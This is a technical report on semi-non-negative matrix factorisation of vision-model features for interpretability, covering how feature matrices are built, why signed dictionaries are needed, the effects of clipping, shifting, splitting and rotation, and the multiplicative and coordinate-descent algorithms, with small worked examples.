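# Semi-Non-Negative Matrix Factorisation of Image Features: Signed Concept Directions and Non-Negative Activations

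## What is factorised, and what do the two factors mean?

Semi-non-negative matrix factorisation (semi-NMF) approximates a table of numbers by the product of two smaller tables, one of which has no negative entries. Researchers who want to understand neural networks apply it to the numbers that a vision model computes between receiving an image and producing an output. These numbers are hard to interpret individually because each one often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers hope that a modest set of directions, each a fixed pattern across all the numbers, will match things a person can name, such as a bird's tail or a patch of sky. Semi-NMF produces candidate directions without labels and gives the strength of each direction in each image.

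### From images to a matrix

A vision model passes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new array of numbers. An analyst picks one layer and records its output as the image's features.

Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, describe the output of a layer in a convolutional network as a grid of height h and width w with c channels. Each grid position corresponds to a patch of pixels in the original image, and the c channel values at that position describe the patch. In deep layers c is often 256 or 512. They unfold each image's grid into h·w rows of length c, then stack the rows from all images into one matrix. Ten images with a 14 by 14 grid and 512 channels would give a matrix of 1,960 rows and 512 columns. The order of the rows has no effect on the factorisation, so the method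 ignores each patch's position in the image, but an analyst who records the position for each row can restore it afterwards.

The other common choice is one row per image or per crop. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, cut crops out of the images, resize them to the model's input size, run them through the model and average the output over all grid positions, so each crop contributes one vector. Cropping helps with naming the concepts later, because a crop usually shows fewer things than a whole photograph. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, give this reason for using evenly spaced patches.

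The choice of images matters as much as how they are entered into the matrix. For CRAFT, Fel and colleagues use all the images that the model assigned to a class, including those it misclassified, because using only correct classifications would hide the model's biases and failures. In *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) study image-captioning models with a method called CoX-LMM. They collect the images for which the model produces a given word, such as "Dog", and take the model's internal vector at that word. A dictionary learned from these vectors describes variation among dogs rather than everything the model represents.

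Either way the result is the feature matrix A, with n rows (images, crops or patches) and p columns (features).

### The definition

Semi-NMF looks for two matrices whose product comes close to A:

A ≈ UWᵀ, with A of size n × p, U of size n × k, and W of size p × k.

The dictionary W holds k concept directions as its columns. The activations U hold the strengths. The method picks both so as to solve

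minimise ‖A − UWᵀ‖² over U and W, subject to U ≥ 0.

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, so the objective is the sum of the squared entries of the difference between A and its reconstruction. The condition U ≥ 0 means that every entry of U must be non-negative, while the entries of W can have any sign. The analyst sets k in advance, usually far below both n and p; Parekh and colleagues use 20 directions per word. Standard algorithms alternate between improving W and improving U.

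Written for a single image, the formula is a weighted sum. If aᵢ is row i of A and wⱼ is column j of W, then

aᵢ ≈ Uᵢ₁w₁ + Uᵢ₂w₂ + … + Uᵢₖwₖ.

Because the weights cannot be negative, the model can add more or less of a direction to an image but cannot subtract it. Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, call a weighted sum of this kind a conic combination. All the conic combinations of a given set of directions form a cone.

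A **column of W** is a concept direction. It has p entries, one for each feature, and lies in the same space as the images' feature vectors. A positive entry means that the concept increases that feature, and a negative entry means that it decreases it. A column is almost impossible to interpret on its own because the individual features have no names. Parekh and colleagues use vectors from inside a language model, so they can pass a direction through the model's output layer and list the words that it makes most probable. A plain image classifier has no such vocabulary for interpreting its inner layers.

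A **row of U** is the recipe for one image: so much of the first concept, so much of the second, and so on.

A **column of U** holds one concept's activations across the whole collection. To name the concept, the analyst sorts the column and looks for what the images with the largest values have in common. When the rows of A are patches, the column also shows where the concept appears in each image. Collins and colleagues cut the column into one piece per image and reshape each piece into an h by w grid, which gives a heat map of the concept. The map is coarse because deep layers have few grid positions.

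The top images are a small sample of a concept's column of U, so they can be a misleading guide to the concept. Kondapaneni and colleagues point out that two concepts can share the same top images while their strengths over all the remaining images are uncorrelated. The values in U also have no absolute scale, because doubling a direction and halving its column of U leaves the product unchanged. Values within one column can be compared directly, but comparing values across columns requires directions of equal length or some other agreed scale.

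### Three images, two features

An example small enough to check by hand has three images, two features and two concept directions, w₁ = (1, −1) and w₂ = (1, 1).

| Image | Features (row of A) | Activations (row of U) | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −2) | (2, 0) | 2·(1, −1) + 0·(1, 1) = (2, −2) |
| 2 | (3, 3) | (0, 3) | 0·(1, −1) + 3·(1, 1) = (3, 3) |
| 3 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 1·(1, −1) + 1·(1, 1) = (2, 0) |

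All three reconstructions are exact, so the squared error is zero. This is because the example has as many directions as features, which also means it compresses nothing. The example shows how to read the factors, but the error will not be zero with real features.

Suppose w₁ stands for stripes and w₂ for grass. The first column of U is (2, 0, 1), so image 1 has the most stripes, image 3 has some and image 2 has none. The second column is (0, 3, 1), so image 2 has the most grass. Image 3 contains both, as a photo of a zebra in a field might.

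In image 3, the second feature is 0 because the stripes lower it by 1 and the grass raises it by 1. An analyst who looked at that feature alone would miss both effects. The activations are never negative, but their effects on a feature can cancel because the directions can have both positive and negative entries.

In this example, the non-negative combinations of (1, −1) and (1, 1) form a cone, which contains exactly the vectors whose first feature is at least as large as the absolute value of the second. All three images lie in this cone. A fourth image with features (−1, 0) would lie outside it, and its best approximation would be the zero vector.

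### The assumption that a concept is a direction

Calling a column of W a "concept" assumes that the model represents a nameable thing by moving its features along one fixed direction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this as the linear representation hypothesis in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks. On their account, a concept is linear if adding its direction to the model's internal vector changes the model's behaviour accordingly, and if projecting the vector onto that direction gives approximately the concept's strength. The weak version of the hypothesis is that some concepts are linear, and the strong version is that all concepts are best represented this way, so that the whole vector is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions.

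Semi-NMF has the same form as the strong version of the hypothesis, but it forbids negative weights, which the hypothesis allows, and permits only k directions. Both constraints are modelling choices intended to make the factors readable, and neither follows from the hypothesis.

The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. Barez and colleagues support the weak version by citing the success of simple linear classifiers in reading concepts off the internal vectors of many models, and experiments in which pushing a model along a single direction changed its behaviour as intended. Against the strong version, they list features that interact non-linearly and features that spread over several subspaces. They regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) studies DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, with a dictionary of 32,000 directions.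 It reports that the representations were partly dense, meaning that they did not separate cleanly into a few active concepts at a time, and that the learned directions resembled each other more than they would in an ideally spread-out dictionary. The researchers take this as a sign that a sparse sum of directions leaves out part of how the model organises its features, and they propose a different geometry, the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis.

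Semi-NMF returns k directions for any matrix, even one filled with noise. A low squared error shows that the directions together rebuild the features well, but it is not evidence that each direction represents something on its own. Kondapaneni and colleagues define a visual concept more modestly, as a class of images that produce similar patterns in the layer, and this seems a safer starting point. A column of U can support a claim about such a class fairly directly, but the claim that the model itself uses the corresponding direction as a unit needs further tests.

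### Sign patterns and the name

Semi-NMF belongs to a family of factorisations that share the form A ≈ UWᵀ but place different constraints on U and W. *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008), which introduced semi-NMF, compares it with two older methods, singular value decomposition (SVD) and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). SVD is the standard tool for approximating a matrix by a smaller number of components and is the basis of principal component analysis.

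| Method | Feature matrix A | Dictionary W | Activations U |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | any sign | any sign | any sign |
| NMF | non-negative | non-negative | non-negative |
| Semi-NMF | any sign | any sign | non-negative |

As the table shows, NMF requires non-negative entries in the data matrix and both factors, while semi-NMF requires them in only one factor, hence the name. Some authors abbreviate it to SNMF, and "signed NMF" here means the same thing. The three-image example fits semi-NMF because every entry of U is zero or more, but not NMF, because A contains a −2 and W contains a −1.

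Ding and colleagues compare the SVD and semi-NMF on a small matrix of seven data vectors with five features each, which they reconstruct from two components. The vectors' weights on these components ranged from −0.52 to 0.60 with the SVD and from 0.11 to 1.16 with semi-NMF. The residual error was 0.27940 for the SVD and 0.27944 for semi-NMF, so the sign constraint barely increased the error in this case. A single 5 by 7 matrix is weak evidence that the same would hold for a layer with hundreds of features.

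Factorisation methods can constrain more than the signs of the factors. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) write several concept-extraction methods as the same squared-error problem under different constraints in *Archetypal SAE*. K-means clustering assigns each image exactly one concept. Principal component analysis requires the concept directions to be at right angles to each other. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild features, computes non-negative activations with a trained encoder and limits how many can be non-zero.

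### The letters change from paper to paper

These papers use the same letters for different things. Some also store images as columns and others as rows, which transposes the whole equation. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025), which applies semi-NMF to language models, uses another set of symbols.

| Work | Data | Dictionary | Activations | Equation |
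|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues, CRAFT | A, images as rows | W | U | A ≈ UWᵀ |
| Ding and colleagues | X, data as columns | F | G | X ≈ FGᵀ |
| Gillis and Kumar | M, data as columns | U | V | M ≈ UV |
| Parekh and colleagues, CoX-LMM | Z, images as columns | U | V | Z ≈ UV |
| Shafran and colleagues | A, tokens as columns | Z | Y | A ≈ ZY |
| Collins and colleagues | A, patches as rows | W, directions as rows | H | A ≈ HW |
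| Kondapaneni and colleagues | A, patches as rows | W, directions as rows | U | A ≈ UW |
| Fel and colleagues, Archetypal SAE | A, images as rows | D | Z | A ≈ ZDᵀ |

The most confusing symbols are U and Z. U is the dictionary in two of these works and the activations in two others. Z is the data in one, the dictionary in another and the activations in a third. It is safer to identify the activations by the condition "≥ 0" than by letter, because in semi-NMF the factor with that condition always holds the activations.

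Terminology also varies. Many authors use "activations" for the outputs of the network's layer, and Shafran and colleagues use "features" for the columns of the dictionary. In this report, the notation follows CRAFT, the layer's outputs are always called "features", and "activations" refers only to U.

### Where the method comes from

NMF goes back to Paatero and Tapper in 1994. It became well known in image analysis through Lee and Seung, who applied it to photographs of faces in 1999. According to *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014), they found that it automatically extracted some interpretable features. Pixel brightness is never negative, so NMF's sign conditions suited the data.

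Ding, Li and Jordan dropped the non-negativity condition on the data and the dictionary. Their draft dates from October 2008, and the article was published in 2010. They developed semi-NMF from work on clustering, without neural networks in mind.

In 2018, Collins and colleagues factorised the internal outputs of image classifiers instead of pixels. To their knowledge, nobody had applied NMF to a trained network in this way before. They used ordinary NMF, which was possible because many convolutional networks set every negative output to zero. In 2022, CRAFT also assumed non-negative features and extended the factorisation into a fuller method for explaining a classifier's decisions.

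In 2024 Parekh and colleagues replaced NMF with semi-NMF because their internal vectors had both positive and negative entries, and described the variant as new to concept extraction. However, Barez and colleagues note that Yun and co-authors had factorised the hidden states of the language model BERT in a similar way in 2021, with a signed dictionary and non-negative coefficients. In 2025 Fel and colleagues ran semi-NMF on the features of four large vision models (ConvNeXt, DINO, SigLIP and ViT) as a classical baseline for sparse autoencoders, and Shafran and colleagues applied it to the inner layers of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2.

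## Why allow negative numbers in the dictionary?

Ordinary NMF needs a feature matrix without negative entries. Some layers of a vision model produce one, usually because they apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(x, 0), to each feature, as many convolutional networks do. Averaging a ReLU layer's output over the grid, as Fel and colleagues do in CRAFT, keeps it non-negative. Many newer models have no ReLU layer at the points analysts want to study.

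### Which features are signed

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. Just before each addition, the layer multiplies by a matrix with positive and negative weights, so the residual stream has entries of both signs too. The image embeddings of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, also have entries of both signs because they come from a matrix multiplication. The transformer versions of DINO, a family of vision models trained without labels, end with a normalisation step that subtracts each vector's mean, which leaves both positive and negative values.

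Many transformers also replace ReLU with the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU), a smooth function whose output can fall to about −0.17. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (2024) gives GELU as the reason NMF cannot handle video transformers, and instead uses Convex-NMF, a form of semi-NMF in which every direction is a weighted average of the data. GELU is only part of the reason, because a residual stream would be signed even if every GELU were a ReLU. Shafran and colleagues give a similar motive for language models, where the neurons inside a layer often take both positive and negative values across architectures.

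Whether a feature matrix contains negative numbers depends on the layer and the preprocessing as well as the architecture. A convolutional layer's output is signed before the ReLU and non-negative after it, and subtracting the mean from each feature makes almost any matrix signed. In one study, Kondapaneni and colleagues use NMF for ResNets, which are convolutional networks with ReLU, and semi-NMF for vision transformers, from which they take the class token, a single vector that summarises the image. NMF can be applied unchanged to layers that end in a ReLU, so Barez and colleagues go too far when they consider classical NMF unsuitable for neural networks because the features can be negative. They also report that most work has moved to semi-NMF.

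### Why NMF cannot rebuild signed features

The reconstruction of feature j in image i is

Uᵢ₁Wⱼ₁ + Uᵢ₂Wⱼ₂ + … + UᵢₖWⱼₖ.

If U and W have no negative entries, every entry of their product is zero or more. The closest that NMF can come to a feature value of −2 is therefore 0, with a squared error of 4. Over the whole matrix, the squared error is at least the sum of the squares of A's negative entries. If a layer's values are spread symmetrically around zero, this is half of the matrix's total sum of squares. Adding more concepts cannot reduce the error below this bound, which does not depend on k.

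The standard algorithms for NMF also fail on such data. They multiply each entry of U and W by a ratio computed from A, and negative data can make that ratio negative. Green and Bailey (2023), in *Algorithms for Non-Negative Matrix Factorization on Noisy Data With Negative Values*, surveyed how public software handles negative entries. The Python library scikit-learn stops with an error, while NonnegMFPy replaces them with zero. An NMF package for R lets the user replace them with zero, shift the whole matrix upwards, take absolute values, or fit the positive and negative entries separately.

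### Clipping, shifting and splitting

The three images from the previous section show what each workaround does to the data.

| Image | Original | Clipped at zero | Absolute value | Shifted by 2 | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (stripes) | (2, −2) | (2, 0) | (2, 2) | (4, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 2) |
| 2 (grass) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (5, 5) | (3, 0, 3, 0) |
| 3 (both) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (4, 2) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |

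Clipping turns (2, −2) into (2, 0), which is also the feature vector of image 3, so no later step can tell the striped animal from the striped animal in a field. The reconstruction error can still be zero, because NMF can rebuild the clipped matrix perfectly from the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), with activations (2, 0) for images 1 and 3 and (0, 3) for image 2. This factorisation gives image 3 no activation for grass. Taking absolute values is no better, since it makes the stripes in image 1 point in the same direction as grass.

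Clipping can also add a positive offset that was not in the data. Suppose a feature's true value is 0 and two noisy measurements give −1 and 1. Their average is 0, but after clipping it is 0.5. Green and Bailey demonstrated this effect on 500 simulated signals, each with two peaks and a true value near zero elsewhere. They added noise, clipped the negative values and fitted two NMF directions. Both directions had a positive offset away from the peaks.

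In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) clipped the features of five image classifiers with a ReLU before applying NMF. Clipping changes nothing in a layer that already ends in a ReLU, as layers usually do in the two ResNets and the VGG network they studied. MobileNetV3, another of the five, has deeper layers with an activation function whose output can be as low as −0.375, so clipping can discard negative values there. Much more would be lost in a residual stream, where a large share of the entries is negative.

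**Shifting** adds a constant to every entry, just large enough to remove the negative ones. In the example the constant is 2. The three images stay distinct, but the angle between images 1 and 2 shrinks from 90 to 45 degrees. The shift adds (2, 2) to every image, and in this example that vector is two units of grass. With more features, the added vector will rarely match a concept, so the factorisation has to use one of its k directions for it or mix it into all of them. The most negative entry in the matrix determines the size of the shift. If nearly all values lie within 1 of zero but one is −50, the constant is 50, and the factorisation will mostly fit the constant.

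Ding and colleagues tested shifting on Wave, a public dataset of 5,000 signed examples in two classes. They ran semi-NMF and Convex-NMF on the original data and on a shifted copy, used the activations to sort the examples into two clusters, and measured accuracy as the share of examples in the cluster that best matched their class. Shifting reduced accuracy from 0.590 to 0.503 for semi-NMF and from 0.5738 to 0.5297 for Convex-NMF. Because semi-NMF can handle signed data, the test separates the effect of the shift from the effect of constraining W. A score of 0.503 is close to what guessing would give with two classes of equal size, but 0.590 was not far above that either, and Wave does not consist of neural network features. The result is evidence against shifting data routinely, but it gives little idea of how much harm shifting would do on a vision transformer.

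Green and Bailey shift the data more carefully, by adding the same fixed constant to the data and to the reconstruction. The constants cancel in the error, so the method fits the original data and uses the shift only to keep the update rules valid. This suits their field, astronomy, where the true signal is never negative and negative measurements are noise. But the dictionary and activations still have no negative entries, so the method would leave the negative part of a residual stream unexplained.

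**Splitting** replaces each feature with two, its positive part and the size of its negative part, so a matrix with p columns becomes one with 2p. The four numbers in the table are the positive and negative parts of the first feature, followed by those of the second. Subtracting each negative part from the matching positive part restores the original feature. Applying the same subtraction to the dictionary gives signed directions, which turns any factorisation of the split matrix into a semi-NMF of A.

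The reverse does not hold, because splitting does not preserve sums. In the original features, image 3 is one unit of stripes plus one unit of grass: (1, −1) + (1, 1) = (2, 0). After splitting, the same sum is (1, 0, 0, 1) + (1, 0, 1, 0) = (2, 0, 1, 1), but image 3 is (2, 0, 0, 0). The best non-negative combination of the two split directions leaves a squared error of 4/3. No other pair of directions can rebuild the split matrix exactly either, because its three rows are linearly independent, so NMF needs three concepts instead of the two that semi-NMF needs.

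*Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints* (Hoyer, 2004) applies NMF to small patches of natural photographs. Hoyer filtered out gradual changes in brightness, which leaves signed values, and split these into one channel for positive contrast and one for negative contrast. NMF represented the patches with round blobs instead of the oriented edges and lines that he and others regard as the best low-level description of natural images. Edges appeared when he also forced the activations to be sparse, so the split data still contained them, but non-negativity alone was not enough to find them.

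### The argument for parts

If all these workarounds are poor, the obvious step is to allow negative numbers in W. But this gives up the property that made NMF attractive, which is that concepts can only add to a feature when the dictionary is non-negative. Lee and Seung argued that this suits the way parts make up a whole, since a face is a nose plus a mouth plus eyes. Hoyer recounts that the directions they found in photographs of faces did look like these parts.

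Requiring U and W to be non-negative guarantees that a concept's contribution to a feature never exceeds the feature's reconstructed value. When that value is zero, no active concept uses the feature. An analyst can therefore infer that a concept is absent from the absence of its features.

Whether NMF finds parts depends on the data. Hoyer ran it on two collections of face photographs. It produced parts on the collection that Lee and Seung had used, but patterns covering the whole face on the other, known as ORL. The ORL result confirmed an earlier finding by Li and co-authors, who attributed the difference mainly to how well the faces had been aligned by hand. Ding and colleagues also accept that NMF does not necessarily recover parts or produce sparse factors.

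The case for a non-negative W is also weaker in a model's deep layers than it is for pixels. In a photograph each feature is a location, so a direction that uses few features covers a small region that a person can recognise. The features in a deep layer are channels, and using only a few of them does not limit a direction to a region of the image. When NMF on deep features picks out an elephant's legs, the region comes from the activations of the patches, which are non-negative in semi-NMF too. A non-negative W is still useful where the channels are meaningful.

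Reconstruction error is a poor basis for choosing between NMF and semi-NMF. Every NMF solution also satisfies the conditions of semi-NMF, so the best semi-NMF with the same k always has an error at least as low. On data without negative entries, allowing negative numbers in the dictionary may bring no other benefit. Ding and colleagues found that NMF clustered slightly better than semi-NMF on four of their five non-negative datasets.

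### Cancellation and the meaning of a negative entry

With a signed dictionary, the guarantee about absent features no longer holds, as the zero in image 3 shows. The contributions that cancel can be much larger than in that example. The directions (1, −10) and (1, 10) also add up to (2, 0), but they contribute −10 and 10 to the second feature, whose value is 0. Collins and colleagues attribute the difficulty of interpreting the components found by principal component analysis to this kind of cancellation. Semi-NMF removes one source of cancellation by forbidding negative weights, but negative entries in the dictionary can still cause it.

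The −1 in the stripes direction means only that stripes lower the second feature. It does not imply that this feature detects missing stripes or that the model represents stripes and grass as opposites.

The sign also depends on where zero lies. Image 3 has the features (2, 0). The averages over the three images are 7/3 for the first feature and 1/3 for the second, so subtracting them turns image 3 into (−1/3, −1/3), although the image itself hasn't changed. In centred data, a negative dictionary entry means that the concept moves a feature towards values below its average, even though the original feature may never have been negative.

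### Rotating the features

Even with a fixed zero, a sign depends on the axes along which the features are measured. An orthogonal matrix R, for which RRᵀ is the identity matrix, rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Suppose an analyst rotates every image's features, so that A becomes AR, and rotates the dictionary to match, so that W becomes RᵀW. The new reconstruction is

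U(RᵀW)ᵀ = UWᵀR,

and the new difference between data and reconstruction is

AR − UWᵀR = (A − UWᵀ)R.

Multiplying by R does not change the length of any row, so

‖(A − UWᵀ)R‖² = ‖A − UWᵀ‖².

The activations U and rotated dictionary RᵀW are a valid solution for AR with the same error, because U is still non-negative and semi-NMF doesn't restrict the signs in RᵀW. Since R can be undone, rotating the dictionary in the best solution for A always gives the best solution for AR. This isn't true of NMF, because a rotation can put negative numbers into the features, the dictionary or both.

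A minus sign may mean little, as rotating the example by 45 degrees shows. This rotation turns a vector (x, y) into ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2).

| | Before | After | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes direction | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) | – |
| Grass direction | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | – |
| Image 1 | (2, −2) | (2.83, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Image 2 | (3, 3) | (0, 4.24) | (0, 3) |
| Image 3 | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) | (1, 1) |

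All the negative numbers are gone, and nothing cancels in image 3 any more. The concepts, their strengths and the error are unchanged. Ordinary NMF could have found the same factorisation on the new axes.

Rotating the axes cannot remove the negative entries from every signed dictionary. Two vectors without negative entries are never more than 90 degrees apart, and rotation preserves angles, so a dictionary with two directions further apart than that will have a negative entry on any set of axes. When both directions are active in an image, they partly cancel each other in the feature vector as a whole. Stripes and grass are exactly 90 degrees apart, so they cancelled in single entries only because of the choice of axes. An analyst concerned about cancellation should therefore check the angles between active directions before the signs of single entries.

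How much this matters for a real layer depends on whether its axes are special. They are special after a ReLU, because the function acts on each feature separately and rotating the features first would change the result. They may not be in embeddings from contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar vectors to two altered copies of one image and dissimilar vectors to different images. It measures similarity by a dot product, which stays the same if all the vectors rotate together. CLIP compares images and captions in this way, so its training objective does not favour any particular set of axes. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) requires features to be non-negative during training, partly to remove this freedom, since a rotation usually produces negative numbers. About 90% of the resulting features were zero for any given image, whereas ordinary contrastive features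 were not sparse.

The most direct evidence that axes can be arbitrary comes from language models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine independently trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model. A sparse autoencoder fitted to one copy's residual stream reconstructed another's worse than predicting the average would. After a single rotation to align the two copies, the same autoencoder explained 85 to 99% of the variance. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. If the residual streams of vision transformers behave the same way, the sign of an entry in W could change from one training run to the next while the concept stayed the same. However, rotation raised the agreement between the codes' firing patterns only from 0.01–0.07 to 0.25–0.44, so the copies differed in more than their axes.

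One experiment on a vision transformer suggests that some axes do matter. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) identifies two features that stand out by their magnitude and position. Disabling both reduced the model's accuracy by about 7% on CIFAR100, which has 100 image classes, but had no such effect on the easier CIFAR10, which has ten. If the layer's axes were entirely arbitrary, two features would be unlikely to matter this much, so a negative entry of W for either one may well be worth interpreting. For features without such evidence, the activations and the angles between directions are safer to interpret, because neither depends on the choice of axes.

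## How is the factorisation computed?

No general formula gives the best U and W together, but finding one factor with the other fixed is a much easier least-squares problem. The usual algorithms therefore start from a guess for U, then alternate between improving W with U fixed and improving U with W fixed. Neither step can raise the squared error, and the analyst stops when the error is barely falling.

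### The dictionary step

W has no sign constraint, so calculus gives the best W for a fixed U. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives WUᵀU = AᵀU, and therefore

W = AᵀU(UᵀU)⁻¹.

For each concept, the product AᵀU adds up the images' features, weighted by how active the concept is in each image. The k × k matrix UᵀU measures how much the concepts are active in the same images. Multiplying AᵀU by the inverse of UᵀU corrects for this overlap. Without the correction, the features of a zebra in a field would count in full towards both stripes and grass.

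In the three-image example, the activations are (2, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), which give

UᵀU = [[5, 1], [1, 10]] and AᵀU = [[6, 11], [−4, 9]].

The inverse of UᵀU is [[10, −1], [−1, 5]] divided by 49. Multiplying the two gives W = [[1, 1], [−1, 1]], whose columns are the stripes direction (1, −1) and the grass direction (1, 1).

UᵀU has no inverse if a concept is inactive in every image, or if two columns of U are multiples of each other. In these cases, Ding and colleagues use the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse that exists for every matrix. Shafran and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of UᵀU, which makes it invertible but slightly worsens the fit.

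### Updating the activations by multiplication

The same formula would not work for U, because it could return negative numbers. Ding and colleagues instead multiply each entry of U by a factor that is never negative. They first split a signed matrix M into its positive part M⁺ and the size of its negative part M⁻, so that M = M⁺ − M⁻ and neither part has negative entries. The update is

Uᵢⱼ ← Uᵢⱼ · √( ([AW]⁺ᵢⱼ + [U(WᵀW)⁻]ᵢⱼ) / ([AW]⁻ᵢⱼ + [U(WᵀW)⁺]ᵢⱼ) ).

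AW holds the dot product of each image with each direction, and WᵀW holds the dot products between directions. Both can have negative entries when W is signed, so the split is necessary. All four terms under the root are non-negative, so an entry that starts positive can shrink to zero but not become negative.

The denominator minus the numerator equals half the derivative of the squared error with respect to Uᵢⱼ. If the numerator is larger, raising the entry would lower the error, and the factor is above 1. If the denominator is larger, the entry shrinks, and if the two are equal, it stays the same.

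Moving in the right direction is not enough to guarantee a lower error, because a step can overshoot. Ding and colleagues rule this out with an auxiliary function Z(U, U′), where U′ is the current matrix. Z is never below the error, and it equals the error when U = U′. The update rule gives the U that minimises Z, so

error(new U) ≤ Z(new U, U′) ≤ Z(U′, U′) = error(U′).

Z replaces each term of the squared error with a simpler bound that treats every entry of U separately. Terms with a plus sign get a bound proportional to the square of the entry, and terms with a minus sign get a bound that involves its logarithm. Setting the derivative to zero then gives an equation for the square of the entry, which is why the update rule contains a square root.

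The two directions in the example are at right angles, and for image 3, with features (2, 0), the rule reduces to replacing each activation with its square root. An activation that starts at 0.5 becomes 0.71, then 0.84, then 0.92, approaching the correct value of 1. Each update roughly halves the remaining distance, and after ten updates the activation is within 0.001 of the correct value. Ding and colleagues show that the rule generally converges this way near a solution, with each iteration removing a roughly constant share of the remaining distance. This is known as first-order convergence.

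### Updating one concept at a time

Gillis and Kumar update U one column at a time, a method called coordinate descent. For concept j, they subtract the contributions of all the other concepts from A, which leaves the part of the features that concept j should explain. They then compute

uⱼ ← max(0, (A − Σ uₗwₗᵀ)wⱼ / ‖wⱼ‖²),

where uⱼ is column j of U and the sum runs over all concepts l except j. The fraction is the ordinary least-squares weight for each image. If it is negative, zero is the best permitted value, because the error is a parabola in that weight and rises steadily to the right of its lowest point. Each column update is therefore exact as long as the other columns stay fixed.

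In the example, one update takes image 3's activation from 0.5 to 1. One update is enough because the directions are at right angles. When they are not, changing one column changes the best values for the others, so the algorithm has to repeat the updates several times.

Gillis and Kumar have four objections to the multiplicative rule. One is that an entry that reaches zero stays there, because zero times anything is zero. Suppose image 3 has activations (1, 0), so its grass entry is stuck at zero. The reconstruction is (1, −1) and the squared error is 2. Raising the grass activation to 1 would bring the error to zero. The multiplicative rule can never make this change, but coordinate descent makes it in one update.

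An activation can get stuck at zero early, when the dictionary W may still be poor. If an image's dot product with a concept direction is negative or zero, and no other active direction has a negative dot product with that direction, the numerator is zero and a single update sets the activation to zero. Later improvements to W cannot make it positive again.

They also object that the rule may not reach a stationary point, a pair (U, W) from which no small permitted change would lower the error to first order. Ding and colleagues say that their algorithm always converges to a local minimum, but Gillis and Kumar point out that an error that never rises does not guarantee this. Ding and colleagues prove only that, at the limit, each entry of U is zero or the derivative of the error with respect to it is zero. The stuck grass entry meets this condition because it is zero, even though raising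 it would lower the error. Coordinate descent does converge to a stationary point, provided that U and W keep full rank, meaning that no column becomes a linear combination of the others.

The remaining objections to the multiplicative rule are practical. Its denominator can become zero, which causes numerical problems, and it converges much more slowly than coordinate descent, although an iteration takes almost the same amount of computation. Gillis and Kumar support the claim about speed with several comparisons on ordinary NMF, but they do not time the two rules against each other on semi-NMF. Iteration counts from separate studies also suggest that coordinate descent converges faster. Gillis and Kumar usually got good results after 100 to 500 iterations of coordinate descent, while Shafran and colleagues needed well over 1,000 multiplicative iterations on average for Llama 3.1, even with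 their fastest initialisation. However, the two studies used different matrices and stopping rules, and Ding and colleagues report only about 100 iterations for the multiplicative rule on their smaller datasets.

Shafran and colleagues chose the multiplicative rule because it is simple and common in the literature. In their early tests, projected gradient descent, which takes a small step downhill and then sets negative entries to zero, performed about as well. For a new project, coordinate descent looks like the better default because it has the stronger guarantee and is no harder to program.

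### Local minima

Even a stationary point can be far from the best solution. For example, if two images have a single feature with values 3 and −2, one concept can fit only one of them, because activations cannot be negative. The best solution is w = 3 with activations (1, 0), which leaves a squared error of 4. If the search starts with activations (0, 1), the dictionary step gives w = −2. The least-squares weight for image 1 is then −1.5, which the algorithm sets to 0, so the activations no longer change and the squared error stays at 9.

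With only two images, an analyst could try both starts. In general, Gillis and Kumar prove that semi-NMF is NP-hard even with a single concept, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the data. Their argument begins by fixing the length of the single column u at 1. The best direction is then w = Aᵀu, and the squared error is

‖A‖² − ‖Aᵀu‖².

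The vector Aᵀu is a weighted sum of the images' feature vectors, and the task is to find the non-negative weights that make this sum as long as possible. If no two feature vectors have a negative dot product, this is easy because the SVD's first component already gives non-negative weights. If some point in opposing directions, the algorithm must select which images to leave out, and the number of possible choices grows exponentially with the number of images. Ordinary NMF with one concept has no such difficulty on non-negative data, so the hardness comes from the signed features. This is a worst-case result, and many real matrices are easy to factorise.

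Sometimes no best solution exists, though Gillis and Kumar consider this unlikely. They give an example with three images, (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), and two concepts. The directions (1, δ) and (−1, δ) rebuild the third image exactly with activations of 1/(2δ) each, and miss each of the others by δ. Making δ smaller always lowers the error, but at δ = 0 the directions can no longer rebuild the third image. With δ = 0.01 the squared error is only 0.0002, but both activations for the third image are 50 and nearly all of their effect cancels. Two nearly opposite directions with very large activations would be a warning sign of this problem.

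### Choosing a starting point

The result can depend on the starting values, so researchers choose them in several ways. Ding and colleagues run K-means clustering, set Uᵢⱼ to 1 if image i belongs to cluster j and to 0 otherwise, then add 0.2 to every entry. The multiplicative rule cannot change zeros, so without this constant every image would keep a single concept. Gillis and Kumar found that adding the constant also made coordinate descent converge faster and to better solutions.

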